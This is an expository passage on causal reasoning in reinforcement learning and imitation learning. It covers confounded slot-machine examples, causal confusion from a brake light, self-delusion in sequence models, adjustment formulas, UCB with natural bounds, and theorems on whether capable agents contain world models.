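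It could still do much better. A gambler drawn to machine 1 is either sober with no blinking or drunk with blinking, and in those cases machine 2 pays 50% or 40% of the time. Gamblers drawn to machine 2 have the same odds on machine 1, so anyone who always plays the other machine wins 45% of the time. The inclination gives information about the hidden variables, which choosing by coin toss ignores. Bareinboim and colleagues recommend that an agent note what it was about to do before acting, then compare the average payouts of each option *given that inclination*. It can learn these averages by randomising its choices separately for each inclination.

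They tested this in simulations of 1,000 plays. The standard method was Thompson sampling, which picks each machine with the probability that it is the better one, given the results so far. It fell about 150 wins short of the best possible play, as expected for an agent that wins 30% of the time when it could win 45%. This shortfall is called *regret*, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in this casino it keeps growing in proportion to the number of plays. When Bareinboim and colleagues gave the same method the inclination as an extra observation, the regret fell to about 11. Their full method had a regret of about 1. It started with data from other gamblers on what following an inclination pays, so it only had to learn the payout for resisting one.

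Most of the improvement came from adding one observation, the agent's inclination. With that input, the agent's final choice depends only on things it can see, so the lemma holds again. Bareinboim and colleagues object to treating the inclination as just another input because deciding which variables are safe to condition on takes causal knowledge. They're right about variables in general, but the lemma requires only that the inclination come before the agent's action and be available to the agent, and it meets both conditions.

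In response to a version of the casino example, Schulte and Poupart argue that a computer program is unlikely to be in the gambler's position, because its interface defines what can influence its output. This is convincing when the program's outputs are carried out directly, but less so when something can change the action first. For example, the log of a test car might show "brake" both when the program braked and when a safety driver saw a child and hit the pedal. A learner that treated all of these as its own actions would find that braking is associated with near misses, a problem that can be avoided by logging who braked.

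### Copying the brake light

An agent that imitates an expert can go wrong even if it sees everything the expert sees. In *behavioural cloning*, the usual form of imitation learning, a program learns to predict an expert's action from the expert's observations, then takes the predicted action. It doesn't estimate the effects of actions, but it must correctly identify which observations led the expert to act.

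de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of a good driver, the light is an almost perfect predictor of braking, so a network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It makes very few errors on the recordings. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off, and the light stays off because the network doesn't brake. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the view through the windscreen, and it drives well.

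More information made the result worse. The brake light also shows why Schulte and Poupart's premise about time depends on precise records. The light comes on just after the driver brakes, but a recording with one entry per time step may put both in the same entry and list the light among the observations that supposedly led to the action.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five standard test tasks, including the video game Pong, by adding the expert's previous action to what the imitator sees. In the games, the action appeared as a small symbol in the picture. Imitators that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that didn't, or never did as well. In Pong, they were better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings they hadn't trained on, but scored lower when they played.

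De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that shows the same pattern. Networks learned to drive in a realistic video game, and those that were also given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better, but they covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. Ordinary overfitting can't easily explain this, because it would have made the predictions on held-out data worse. The recordings can't reveal the mistake because the light and the braking occur together in all of them.

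De Haan and colleagues propose experimenting as a remedy. They treat each input as either a cause of the expert's action or not, which gives 2ⁿ possible graphs for n inputs. They train one network that can act according to any of these graphs. The network then attempts the task with different sets of inputs switched off, and the total reward from each attempt shows which inputs it should ignore. In two simple control tasks, the method identified the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, it learned to ignore the added symbol and keep using the ball and paddles. A variant that queries the expert for actions in states where the candidate policies disagree worked in the control tasks but not in the video games. Both versions need inputs that separate into distinct variables, and performance fell when de Haan and colleagues mixed together the inputs of one task.

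Later work has tried to do without the experiments. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concentrates on imitators that repeat the expert's previous action. Because the misleading variable is known in advance, its method can train from recordings alone. This works for a common case but doesn't help when nobody knows which input is misleading. As a topic for future research, Schulte and Poupart suggest changing the goal of cloning to matching P(action | do(observation)), which describes what the expert would do if somebody set the observation. For example, switching on the brake light by hand wouldn't make a driver brake.

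The confusion can also arise when a program learns what people want from their choices between pairs of behaviours, as well as when it copies actions. A study described in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) found this in three robot tasks, and the confusion persisted even when the program had many choices to learn from.

### Taking one's own moves as evidence

A different failure occurs when the expert knows something that the imitator can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies this failure in *sequence models*, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence, as a language model predicts the next word. In its simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out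 what the expert knew.

When the expert chooses, the model's predictions are correct. It gives each box a 50% chance of being chosen and, after the choice, predicts a prize with certainty. When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random, say box 1, adds the choice to its record of events, and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 50%. It has treated its own guess as if it were the choice of an expert who knew where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

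In symbols, let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model then observes. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The second leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence that the action would carry if an expert had chosen it. An agent that updates this way learns only from the results of its actions.

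Another example shows how much error the extra factor can cause. Of five slot machines, the best pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that has learned these probabilities starts with no information about which machine is best, tries machine 3 and loses.

If the model counts its own choice as evidence, the weight for machine 3 being best is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the weight for each of the other four is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. After a loss, the probability that machine 3 is best therefore rises from 20% to 33%. If the model treats the choice as an intervention, the weights are 0.25 for machine 3 and 0.75 for each of the others, and the probability falls to about 8%.

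Ortega and colleagues published three runs in which the model treated its choices as evidence and three in which it treated them as interventions, each 20 plays long. In one of the evidence runs, the model played machine 3 on 19 of the 20 plays, although machine 1 was the best and machine 3 kept losing. In another, it mostly played machine 2. By the end of all three intervention runs, the model was mostly playing machine 1. Six runs are too few to measure how often the problem occurs, but the calculation shows why it occurs.

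The same can happen when a language model continues a conversation. If it guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it then uses that guess to predict the next sentence, much as if someone who had read the menu had written it. Ortega and colleagues add that this delusion has little effect when the other observations already reveal the hidden fact. That would be the case if a customer had pasted in the whole menu.

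They also propose a training method that avoids the problem. During training, the model acts, and the expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. The model is penalised for giving the expert's action a low probability. The record contains the model's own actions, which carry no information about the hidden fact, so the model learns not to treat them as evidence.

This requires an expert who is available throughout training. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered the problem open when only recordings are available. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording can't show what would have come next. The model can't use the rest of another recording in which the expert opened box 2, because the prize may have been somewhere else that time. More recordings don't help, so the model needs assumptions about what the expert knew.

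*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treat the two failures as cases of hidden confounding. In the driving example, the hidden cause is the hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake and so turns on the light. This shared description makes it easier to apply methods for one problem to the other, but it doesn't supply the missing facts about what the expert knew.

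### Actions never tried

Even an agent that learns only from its own actions, and knows exactly why it took them, can't learn the effect of an action in situations where it never takes it. The proof of the lemma cancels the probability of taking the action, which requires that probability to be above zero. Schulte and Poupart's player never shoots when injured, so experience under that policy can't show how often an injured player would score by shooting.

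Narrow experience can also mislead an agent about the actions it does take. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues cite recent studies in which too little exploration reinforced misleading correlations. Suppose an agent always collects a key before walking to a locked door. Pushing the door has worked every time, so the agent can learn to ignore the key without making any errors. If somebody places the agent at the door without the key, it will push and expect the door to open.

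Random actions help, but an agent relying on them reaches distant states very slowly. If reaching a room takes 20 correct turns in a row, with two options at each, an agent moving at random gets there about once in a million attempts. Some actions are also too dangerous to try even once, such as swerving a real car into oncoming traffic.

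## Causal inference: working out effects without trying the action

Researchers can't ethically assign people to smoke, and many experiments they could run are expensive. Bareinboim and colleagues cite a survey of trials for drugs approved in the United States in 2015 and 2016, which put the median cost at $41,117 per patient. Records of what people chose to do anyway are much cheaper. But researchers also need assumptions to infer the effects of actions from these records.

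An effect is identifiable if any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and give the same probabilities for the recorded variables also agree on the effect. A single pair that disagrees is enough to show that the effect isn't identifiable. This test assumes the recorded probabilities are known exactly, so small samples are a separate problem.

### The observer gets the health records

The observer of the hockey or soccer players saw 42% of shots score, but only 30% would score if every player had to shoot. Suppose the observer now gets health records for 1,000 of these players, all close to the goal.

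| | Players | Shots | Goals | Goals per shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 500 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Injured | 500 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 210 | 42% |

Pearl's *back-door adjustment* takes the scoring rate in each health group and weights it by that group's share of all players, rather than its share of the shots. With x for shooting, y for scoring and z for health,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.3

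The observer has found the 30% without making anyone shoot.

A second method, *inverse propensity weighting*, gets the same answer by counting some goals more than others. Healthy players shoot 80% of the time, so each of their goals counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 goals. Injured players shoot 20% of the time, so each of theirs counts as 5. The total is 200 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 300 goals from 1,000 players.

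Adjusting for health works because it blocks a *back-door path*, a chain of links between the action and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. The path here is shoot ← health → score. The observer has to block every such path without adjusting for anything that the action affects. Adjusting for whether the shot was on target, for example, would remove part of the effect that the observer wants to measure. Adjusting for a common effect of two variables can also create an association between them, as happened with the rain and the reservoir that both fed the first river.

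The table can't show that health is the only variable that matters. If players also shoot more when the goalkeeper looks tired, and nobody recorded how tired the goalkeeper looked, then the 30% figure is wrong and the records don't show the error.

The method also needs some injured players to have taken shots, but in Schulte and Poupart's version of the example, injured players never shoot. Schulte and Poupart can still calculate that a quarter of shots would score if everyone had to shoot, because their model includes the rule that injured players never score. They couldn't have learned that rule from injured players' shots, because there are none.

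### Records of several decisions

An agent usually makes a series of decisions, and each can depend on how the earlier ones turned out. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a physician treating alcohol dependence. The physician starts with behavioural therapy or medication, sees how much the patient drinks over the next two months, and then either continues or moves to a more intensive plan. If the records include everything that influenced the physician, weighting still works. Each patient's result is now weighted by the inverse of the probability of the whole series of treatments the patient received.

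In the simulated version, the best plan was to start with therapy and then intensify. Weighting by the simulated clinic's recorded probabilities put the plan's success rate at about 68%, the same as a direct calculation from the model. The method runs short of data as the series of decisions gets longer. If a plan has 20 decisions and the recorded physician agreed with it half the time at each one, only about one record in a million follows the whole plan.

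### Getting around a hidden cause

Sometimes an effect is identifiable even though nobody has recorded the confounder. Suppose patients can ask a pharmacy for a drug. Cautious patients are more likely to ask, and more likely to recover anyway, but nobody records who is cautious. The pharmacy is badly run. It gives the drug to 75% of those who ask and, by mistake, to 25% of those who don't, purely at random within each group. Half of all patients ask, and they recover at these invented rates:

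| | Got the drug | Did not get the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 76% | 36% |
| Did not ask | 64% | 24% |

Overall, 66% of those who asked recovered, compared with 34% of those who didn't. Some of that 32-percentage-point gap comes from caution. But within each row, who got the drug was random, so the 40-point difference in recovery between those who got it and those who didn't is the drug's effect. Averaging the two rows gives a recovery rate of 70% with the drug and 30% without it. Asking raises the chance of getting the drug from 25% to 75%. If everyone asked, 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% would recover, and if nobody did, 40% would. Asking therefore raises the recovery rate by 20 points.

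This is *front-door adjustment*. In symbols, with w for getting the drug,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) × Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) × P(x′)

It requires that asking affects recovery only through the drug, and that caution affects who gets the drug only through asking.

Pearl's *do-calculus* covers both adjustments. It has three rules, each with a condition that a researcher can check on the graph. The first lets the researcher drop an observation from a formula, the second lets them exchange an action for an observation, and the third lets them drop an action. If some sequence of these steps removes every "do", the effect is identifiable and the final formula gives its value. Bareinboim and colleagues add that if no sequence does, the graph and the data cannot determine the effect by any method. Efficient algorithms can find such a sequence when one exists.

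### Why more records don't help

Without the health records, the observer knows only that half the players shoot and that 42% of the shots score. Health may affect both the decision to shoot and the result, as before, or the players may decide by coin toss, with every player scoring on 42% of shots. Both cases produce the same records, however long the observer watches. But if everyone had to shoot, 30% would score in the first case and 42% in the second.

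The records do rule out some answers. Of all the players, 21% shot and scored, and they would also have scored if they had been under orders to shoot. Another 29% shot and missed. The remaining half didn't shoot, and perhaps none of them would have scored, or all of them. So the answer lies between 21% and 71%:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

Bareinboim and colleagues credit these *natural bounds* to work by Manski and by Robins around 1990. Narrowing them requires further data or assumptions.

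A gap of this kind can reverse a decision. In their clinic example, treatment 0 is better but looks worse in the records. They construct a second clinic with identical records, in which treatment 0 never works and treatment 1 cures 37.5% of patients of any age. An agent with only the records can't tell which clinic it is in, so it can't tell which treatment to give. They also prove that for every Markov decision process with hidden confounding, there is another with the same recorded transition probabilities and average rewards but different action effects.

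The *causal hierarchy theorem*, which Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved in 2020, extends this to all three of Pearl's levels. Two models are equivalent at a level if every question at that level has the same answer in both. A level *collapses* into the one below in a given model if every model equivalent to that model at the lower level is also equivalent to it at the higher one. Data from the lower level would then be enough to answer every question at the higher level, but the theorem shows that this almost never happens.

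"Almost" has a technical meaning here. The theorem treats causal models as points in a space. The models in which a level collapses take up zero volume in that space, just as a line has zero area, so a model picked at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. The lower level usually fixes an answer at the higher level only through an exact coincidence. For example, if every patient recovers on a treatment, we know what would have happened to any particular patient had they taken it, but if only 99% recover, we don't.

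The theorem is easy to overstate. It covers only what follows from lower-level data alone, so it is consistent with back-door adjustment, which also uses a graph. Lower-level data can still narrow the answers to some higher-level questions, as the bounds of 21% and 71% show. Models in the zero-volume set can also still occur, since the laws of nature aren't drawn at random.

An agent that learns from its own actions has interventional data on them, so it doesn't have to infer their effects from associations. But if it has always set the action itself, it can't work out what happens when others choose. For example, a coach who knows only that players score on 30% of compulsory shots can't work out that they score on 42% of the shots they choose to take. Pearl's second level, intervention, includes the option of leaving everyone alone, but this agent has never tried it.

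### Finding the graph

Most of these calculations assume the graph is known. Causal discovery methods try to find the graph, mainly by checking which variables are independent of each other and whether that changes once a third variable is known.

Take the lever that makes a click, which prompts a keeper to drop a pellet. Suppose the lever sometimes fails to click, other things in the room sometimes click too, and the keeper sometimes misses the sound. Presses and pellets will then tend to go together. But once we know whether there was a click, knowing whether anyone pressed the lever tells us nothing more about the pellet. This suggests that the lever has no separate route to the pellet. Three graphs fit the pattern:

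- lever → click → pellet
- lever ← click ← pellet
- lever ← click → pellet

The data do rule out lever → click ← pellet. In that graph, presses and pellets would be unrelated overall but related among cases with the same click result. For instance, a click without a press would more likely be due to a pellet. This arrangement is called a *collider*. Because its pattern of correlations is distinctive, discovery methods can often work out which way the arrows around it point.

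The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent, either outright or given some of the others. It then orients the links that form colliders, followed by any others that would create a new collider or a loop if they pointed the other way. The remaining links stay undirected. This procedure avoids searching through every possible graph, of which there are about four quintillion for ten variables.

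The algorithm relies on assumptions that can fail. It treats independence as a sign of no direct effect, which would be wrong for the perfect helmsman, whose rudder turned the ship but had no association with its course. In its basic form, it also assumes there are no hidden common causes, such as the unrecorded rain.

We can choose among the three graphs for the lever with one experiment. If we play a recording of the click, only the pellet dispenser responds in the first graph, only the lever in the second, and both in the third. The order of events would also identify the right graph, and an agent usually knows this order because it records what happens step by step. Combining records with experiments can narrow down the graph further than records alone, and Bareinboim and colleagues point to a growing literature on this.

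### Using causal knowledge elsewhere

Even a well-run trial only shows what an action does where the trial took place. Researchers call the problem of applying its result elsewhere *transport*. Suppose the observer moves to a second league, where only 30% of players are healthy. If healthy and injured players score at the same rates as before, the observer can reuse those rates with the new league's health figures:

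P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.22

The asterisk marks probabilities in the new league. If everyone there had to shoot, 22% of shots would score, and the observer can work this out before seeing any shots there. An agent that had learned only the overall 30% would have to learn the new rate from scratch. If the new league also has better goalkeepers, the two scoring rates no longer apply, and the observer needs new data on shots.

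The common argument that causal models make a policy robust to new settings looks too strong. da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained in sunny California that learns to associate blue sky with safety. They write that a policy relying only on causal predictors is inherently robust to a change of setting. Such a policy will be robust to a change in the weather, but not to a change in how the causes work, such as brakes that grip less on ice, so someone still has to know which mechanisms have stayed the same.

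### Is interventional prediction the same as causal inference?

Interventional prediction is a task, and causal inference is one way of doing it. An agent can predict an action's effect without a causal graph if it has tried the action many times. If it hasn't tried the action, it needs causal inference or some other way of generalising from what it has tried.

| | Predicting effects from one's own actions | Inferring effects from other data |
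|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What will happen if I do this here? | What would happen if someone set this variable? |
| Data used | The agent's actions and their results | Records of other people's choices, past experiments, or both |
| Assumptions needed | The agent can observe what drives its choices, and has tried the action in this situation | A causal graph, or other claims about what is hidden |
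| Variables covered | Actions the agent can take and the outcomes it records | Any variable whose effect is identifiable, even if nobody has ever set it |
| When conditions change | The agent has to gather new experience | The researcher can reuse whatever still holds, if the graph shows what that is |

The two columns overlap because an experiment is also a method of causal inference. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced random assignment in agriculture in the 1920s. Farmers tended to use pesticide on their best land, which made the pesticide look more effective than it was, so Fisher assigned it to plots at random. A reinforcement learning agent that explores at random also performs causal inference in this sense, whether or not it represents any causes.

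Bareinboim and colleagues describe the randomised trial as a learning algorithm. It assigns treatments at random to a fixed number of patients, then gives everyone after them the treatment that did better. If the trial is too short, it may pick the wrong treatment, and if it is too long, many patients needlessly get the worse one. They simulated 5,000 patients with treatments whose recovery rates differed by 10 percentage points. They tried five trial lengths, from 100 to 900 patients, and the 500-patient trial lost the fewest recoveries.

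### What causal reinforcement learning adds

*Causal reinforcement learning* is a research programme that gives agents explicit causal assumptions along with their data. One of its aims is to let agents use other people's records even when those records are confounded.

The obvious approach, counting the records as if they were the agent's own results, can mislead the agent. Bareinboim and colleagues tried this in the clinic, where treatment 0 is better by 10 points but the records favour treatment 1. An agent that started with 5,000 records did much worse than one that started with none, and didn't fully correct the bias until the end of a run of 10,000 patients.

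Their alternative builds on a standard method called *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. For each treatment, UCB calculates an optimistic estimate of the recovery rate:

average recovery rate so far + √(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of the current patient and N is how many patients have had that treatment. The agent gives the treatment with the higher estimate. A treatment can therefore get another try either because it has done well or because few patients have had it.

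The improved version, UCB⁺, first calculates the natural bounds from the records and keeps its estimates within them. Suppose the clinic's true recovery rates are 40% on treatment 0 and 10% on treatment 1. The records show that the rate is between 0% and 80% for treatment 0, and between 10% and 30% for treatment 1. The agent starts with treatment 0 because its upper bound is higher. As results come in, the estimate for treatment 0 falls towards 40%, but it is very unlikely to fall below 30%, so the agent has almost no reason to try treatment 1. Ordinary UCB doesn't use the 30% upper bound, so it has to keep trying treatment 1 to check whether it is better.

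For two treatments whose recovery rates differ by Δ, ordinary UCB guarantees that the expected regret after T patients is at most

8 ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3) × Δ

If the worse treatment's ceiling is below the better treatment's true rate, UCB⁺ removes the first term. With a difference of 30 points and 10,000 patients, the worst-case limit on lost recoveries falls from about 247 to about 1.3. In simulation, UCB⁺ also settled on the better treatment almost immediately.

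The gain depends on what the records rule out. When the true rates are 40% and 30%, the ceiling for treatment 1 is 50%, which is too high to rule it out, and UCB⁺ performs about the same as ordinary UCB. But UCB⁺ does no harm if the bounds are accurate, so it is a better way to use confounded records than trusting them completely or throwing them away.

da Costa Cunha and colleagues report a larger-sounding result for learning from records alone. Their method, PACE, uses recorded variables that stand in for the hidden confounder, and earned 65% more reward under confounding. They also built the benchmarks, specifically to contain problems like this one, so the figure shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. It says little about how often suitable stand-ins exist in real records.

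Another aim is to help an agent decide which variables to act on, if any. Suppose the players can pass instead of shooting, and a pass leads to a goal 20% of the time whether or not the player is healthy. If the coach makes everyone shoot, 30% of chances end in a goal. If the coach makes everyone pass, 20% do. If the coach lets the players choose, healthy players turn 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44% of their chances into goals, and injured players 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%, for an average of 31%. A coach who can't see who is injured therefore does best by not interfering, because the players take their own health into account when they choose.

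The number of possible interventions grows quickly with the number of variables. If an agent can switch each of ten variables on, switch it off or leave it alone, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 interventions to compare. Bareinboim and colleagues mention combinations of drugs as a practical case. A causal graph can rule out many of these interventions in advance. In the pharmacy example, once somebody decides who gets the drug, also deciding who asks for it makes no difference to recovery, so the agent never needs to test the two together. The graph has to come from a person who knows the system or from causal discovery.

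## Does a model of action effects contain the causal structure?

An agent that has tried every action in every state many times can estimate the transition function by counting the outcomes. This estimate, called a *world model*, is all the agent needs for planning. But the agent may still not know how the parts of its environment affect one another, because environments with different causal graphs can have the same transition function.

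### Two lamps and a button

Suppose a button lights two lamps, X and Y, while it is held down. Two designs could produce this behavior. In the first, the button powers X, and a light sensor aimed at X switches on Y. In the second, the button powers Y, and a light sensor aimed at Y switches on X. The sensors react almost instantly, so an agent that looks at the lamps once a second always finds both lit or both dark.

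The transition function is the same for both designs. If the agent presses the button, both lamps are lit a second later, and if it doesn't, both are dark. The agent can't learn which design it has by pressing the button repeatedly, but it could find out immediately by unscrewing one bulb.

| | Button lights X, X triggers Y | Button lights Y, Y triggers X |
|---|---|---|
| Press with both bulbs in | Both lit | Both lit |
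| Press with X's bulb out | Both dark | Only Y lit |
| Press with Y's bulb out | Only X lit | Both dark |

Chance failures can give the agent a clue. Suppose that in the first design the button lights X on 90% of presses, and Y follows X 80% of the time. Then both lamps light on 72% of presses, X lights alone on 18%, and neither lights on 10%. Y never lights alone, which suggests that X comes first. But the second design could produce the same figures with an extra wire. The button would light Y on 72% of presses, X would always follow Y, and the wire would light X on about 64% of the presses that left Y dark. If X's bulb were out, Y would never light in the first design but would still light on 72% of presses in the second.

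A learner that prefers simple designs would guess the first one. That preference may be sensible, but it is an assumption about how electricians work, and the agent didn't get it from the transition function.

### Slower lamps and removable bulbs

The problem disappears if the sensors are slow, for example if each takes a full second to react. When the agent holds down the button, X lights first in the first design and Y lights first in the second, and then both lamps are lit. The two transition functions now differ, because pressing the button when both lamps are off leads to different states. In general, a transition function specifies what follows each state, so it includes any effect that takes at least one time step. An agent whose lamps have fast sensors could also tell the designs apart by observing more often, since, as Granger warned, slow recording makes delayed effects look instant.

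The order of events would still mislead an agent that couldn't see the whole state. A hidden timer might light X after one second and Y after two, just as the rain reached one river before the other. The Markov assumption rules this out because it requires the state to include the timer's setting.

The agent could also tell the designs apart if it could unscrew bulbs. Its states would then record which bulbs were in, and every row of the table above would become an entry in the transition function. So a transition function contains the results of interventions that the agent can perform, but a causal model of the lamps covers every intervention on them, including those the agent cannot perform.

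Whether the original transition function counts as a causal model depends partly on the definition. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, count any model that keeps an agent's actions distinct from its observations. By that standard, the button-presser has a causal model, and the model is the same however the lamps are wired. This standard is reasonable for an agent that will only ever press the button, but too loose for one that has to work out what will happen when a bulb burns out.

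### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

The button-presser at least keeps counts. A model-free learner, like the one in the maze that stored only the best result of each turn, has no transition function in its memory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether an agent could become good at a wide range of goals without learning one. They proved that it couldn't, under these assumptions:

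- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, the agent sees the whole state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which requires a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer several such sequences as alternatives. Its *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
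- The agent chooses its actions from the goal and the history so far, without randomising. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, where δ is its *failure rate*.

The paper's example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often, or at least 72% of the time. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent works internally or was trained.

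The proof gives a procedure for recovering the transition function from the agent's choices. Suppose that the lamps light on 70% of presses, and a researcher wants to recover this figure. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways, both of which involve the same ten presses. If the agent starts with one action, it needs at most k of the presses to work, and if it starts with a different action, it needs more than k to work. Its first action therefore shows which outcome it is betting on.

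| k | Chance that at most k presses work | Chance that more than k work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The best policy bets on "more than k" when k is 6 or less, and on "at most k" when k is 7 or more. The researcher raises k until the agent switches bets, then divides that k by the number of presses to get 7/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 switches at the same k, because it can choose the worse bet only if that bet is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one. The researcher can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to rebuild the whole transition function without looking inside the agent.

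The estimate p̂ of a transition probability p satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A bet on 100 presses has a depth of 201, since each press takes two sub-goals and the first action takes one. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is √(0.42/180), or about 0.048. The researcher's estimate would therefore be between about 65% and 75%. The next table gives the largest error for other agents, still with p = 0.7.

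| Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 15 points | 46 points |
| 201 | 5 points | 14 points |
| 2,001 | 1.5 points | 5 points |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must encode an accurate model in its policy if it maintains this performance on very deep goals. The model may still miss rare events. If the lamps lit on only 1% of presses, the largest possible error at depth 201 with a failure rate of 0.1 would be slightly more than 1 percentage point, so the agent might behave as if the lamps never lit.

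These bets are close to direct questions about probability, so it is less surprising that an agent good at them has the answers. But the proof by Richens and colleagues requires the agent to be good at only a small family of bets. They have so far proved the theorem only for goals of this kind, though they expect that many other sets of simple tasks would work as well. If they are right, the theorem would also apply to agents that nobody has trained on these bets.

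### Agents that care only about the next step

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent doesn't need a world model if all its goals concern the very next step. Such an agent can choose perfectly even though we can't use its policy to narrow the possible range of any transition probability.

Suppose the lamps light with the same probability whatever the agent does. Every policy is then equally good at lighting them on the next step, whether that probability is 1% or 99%. An agent that presses the button whenever someone asks for light might be in this environment or in one where pressing helps. Its choice shows only that pressing is at least as good as the alternatives. This ranking of actions is some causal knowledge, but it isn't a model of their effects.

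Longer goals require the agent to know more because it has to weigh one chain of events against another. In the ten-press bet, the agent has to know roughly how often pressing works, not just that pressing is the best way to light the lamps.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each length, and then gave them goals of depth 10 to 600.

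| Goal depth | Average error, 500 steps of training | Average error, 10,000 steps of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

The procedure worked better than the theorem guaranteed. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure's average error was still low for agents that did well on average.

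The errors stopped falling at greater depths, probably because the agents' own estimates were no more accurate than that. With 20 states and 5 actions, 10,000 steps give an agent about 100 tries at each state-action pair. An agent that estimates a 20% probability by counting outcomes over 100 tries will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, which is close to the error that remained.

However, these agents were model-based, so they estimated the transition function from their training data and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices alone when the agent has one. It doesn't test the more interesting case of whether a model-free agent would acquire a model.

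Even a perfect copy of the transition function wouldn't show how the lamps are wired, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They consider a state with two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y within a single time step. An agent can use the transition function to plan optimally for any goal, but almost every transition function is equally consistent with Y affecting X. The agent can therefore achieve new goals without knowing the causal relation between simultaneous variables. Richens and colleagues contrast this with the earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, in which agents must know that relation to adapt to changed environments. Whether an agent uses the model that a researcher can recover from its choices is a separate question.

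### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

An agent could try to avoid learning the probabilities by tossing a coin for each bet. It would then make the better bet half the time, so it would succeed at least half as often as the best policy. Its failure rate would be at most 0.5, and we could infer nothing about the lamps from its choices.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that this is as far as randomising can go. If the failure rate is below 0.5, then whenever one bet is much better than the other, the agent has to choose it more than half the time. The researcher can look for the value of k at which the agent's more frequent choice switches. For a bet on N presses, the error is at most

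√[2p(1 − p)L / N] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)]

With 100 presses, p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 7.4 points, compared with 4.8 for an agent that doesn't randomise. As δ approaches 0.5, L grows without limit and the bound becomes useless.

Cifuentes also extended the result to agents that see only part of the state. Suppose a blindfolded agent faces the ten-press bet. The goal has no time limit and depends on what the lamps do, whether or not the agent can see them. The agent can therefore act at random until it has pressed the button ten times, and the lamps will light as often as they would for an agent that could see. It only has to decide which side of the bet to take, and to choose well it has to know how often the lamps light.

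The blindfolded agent could not have learned this from its observations. The theorem establishes what a successful agent must know but leaves open how it could learn it. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern only the agent's observations. If every state looks the same, the transition probabilities make no difference to such goals, so an optimal agent can ignore them. A penalty for taking too long might also undermine the result, since acting at random is slow. We can therefore conclude little from the extension about an ordinary agent that must infer hidden facts from partial evidence.

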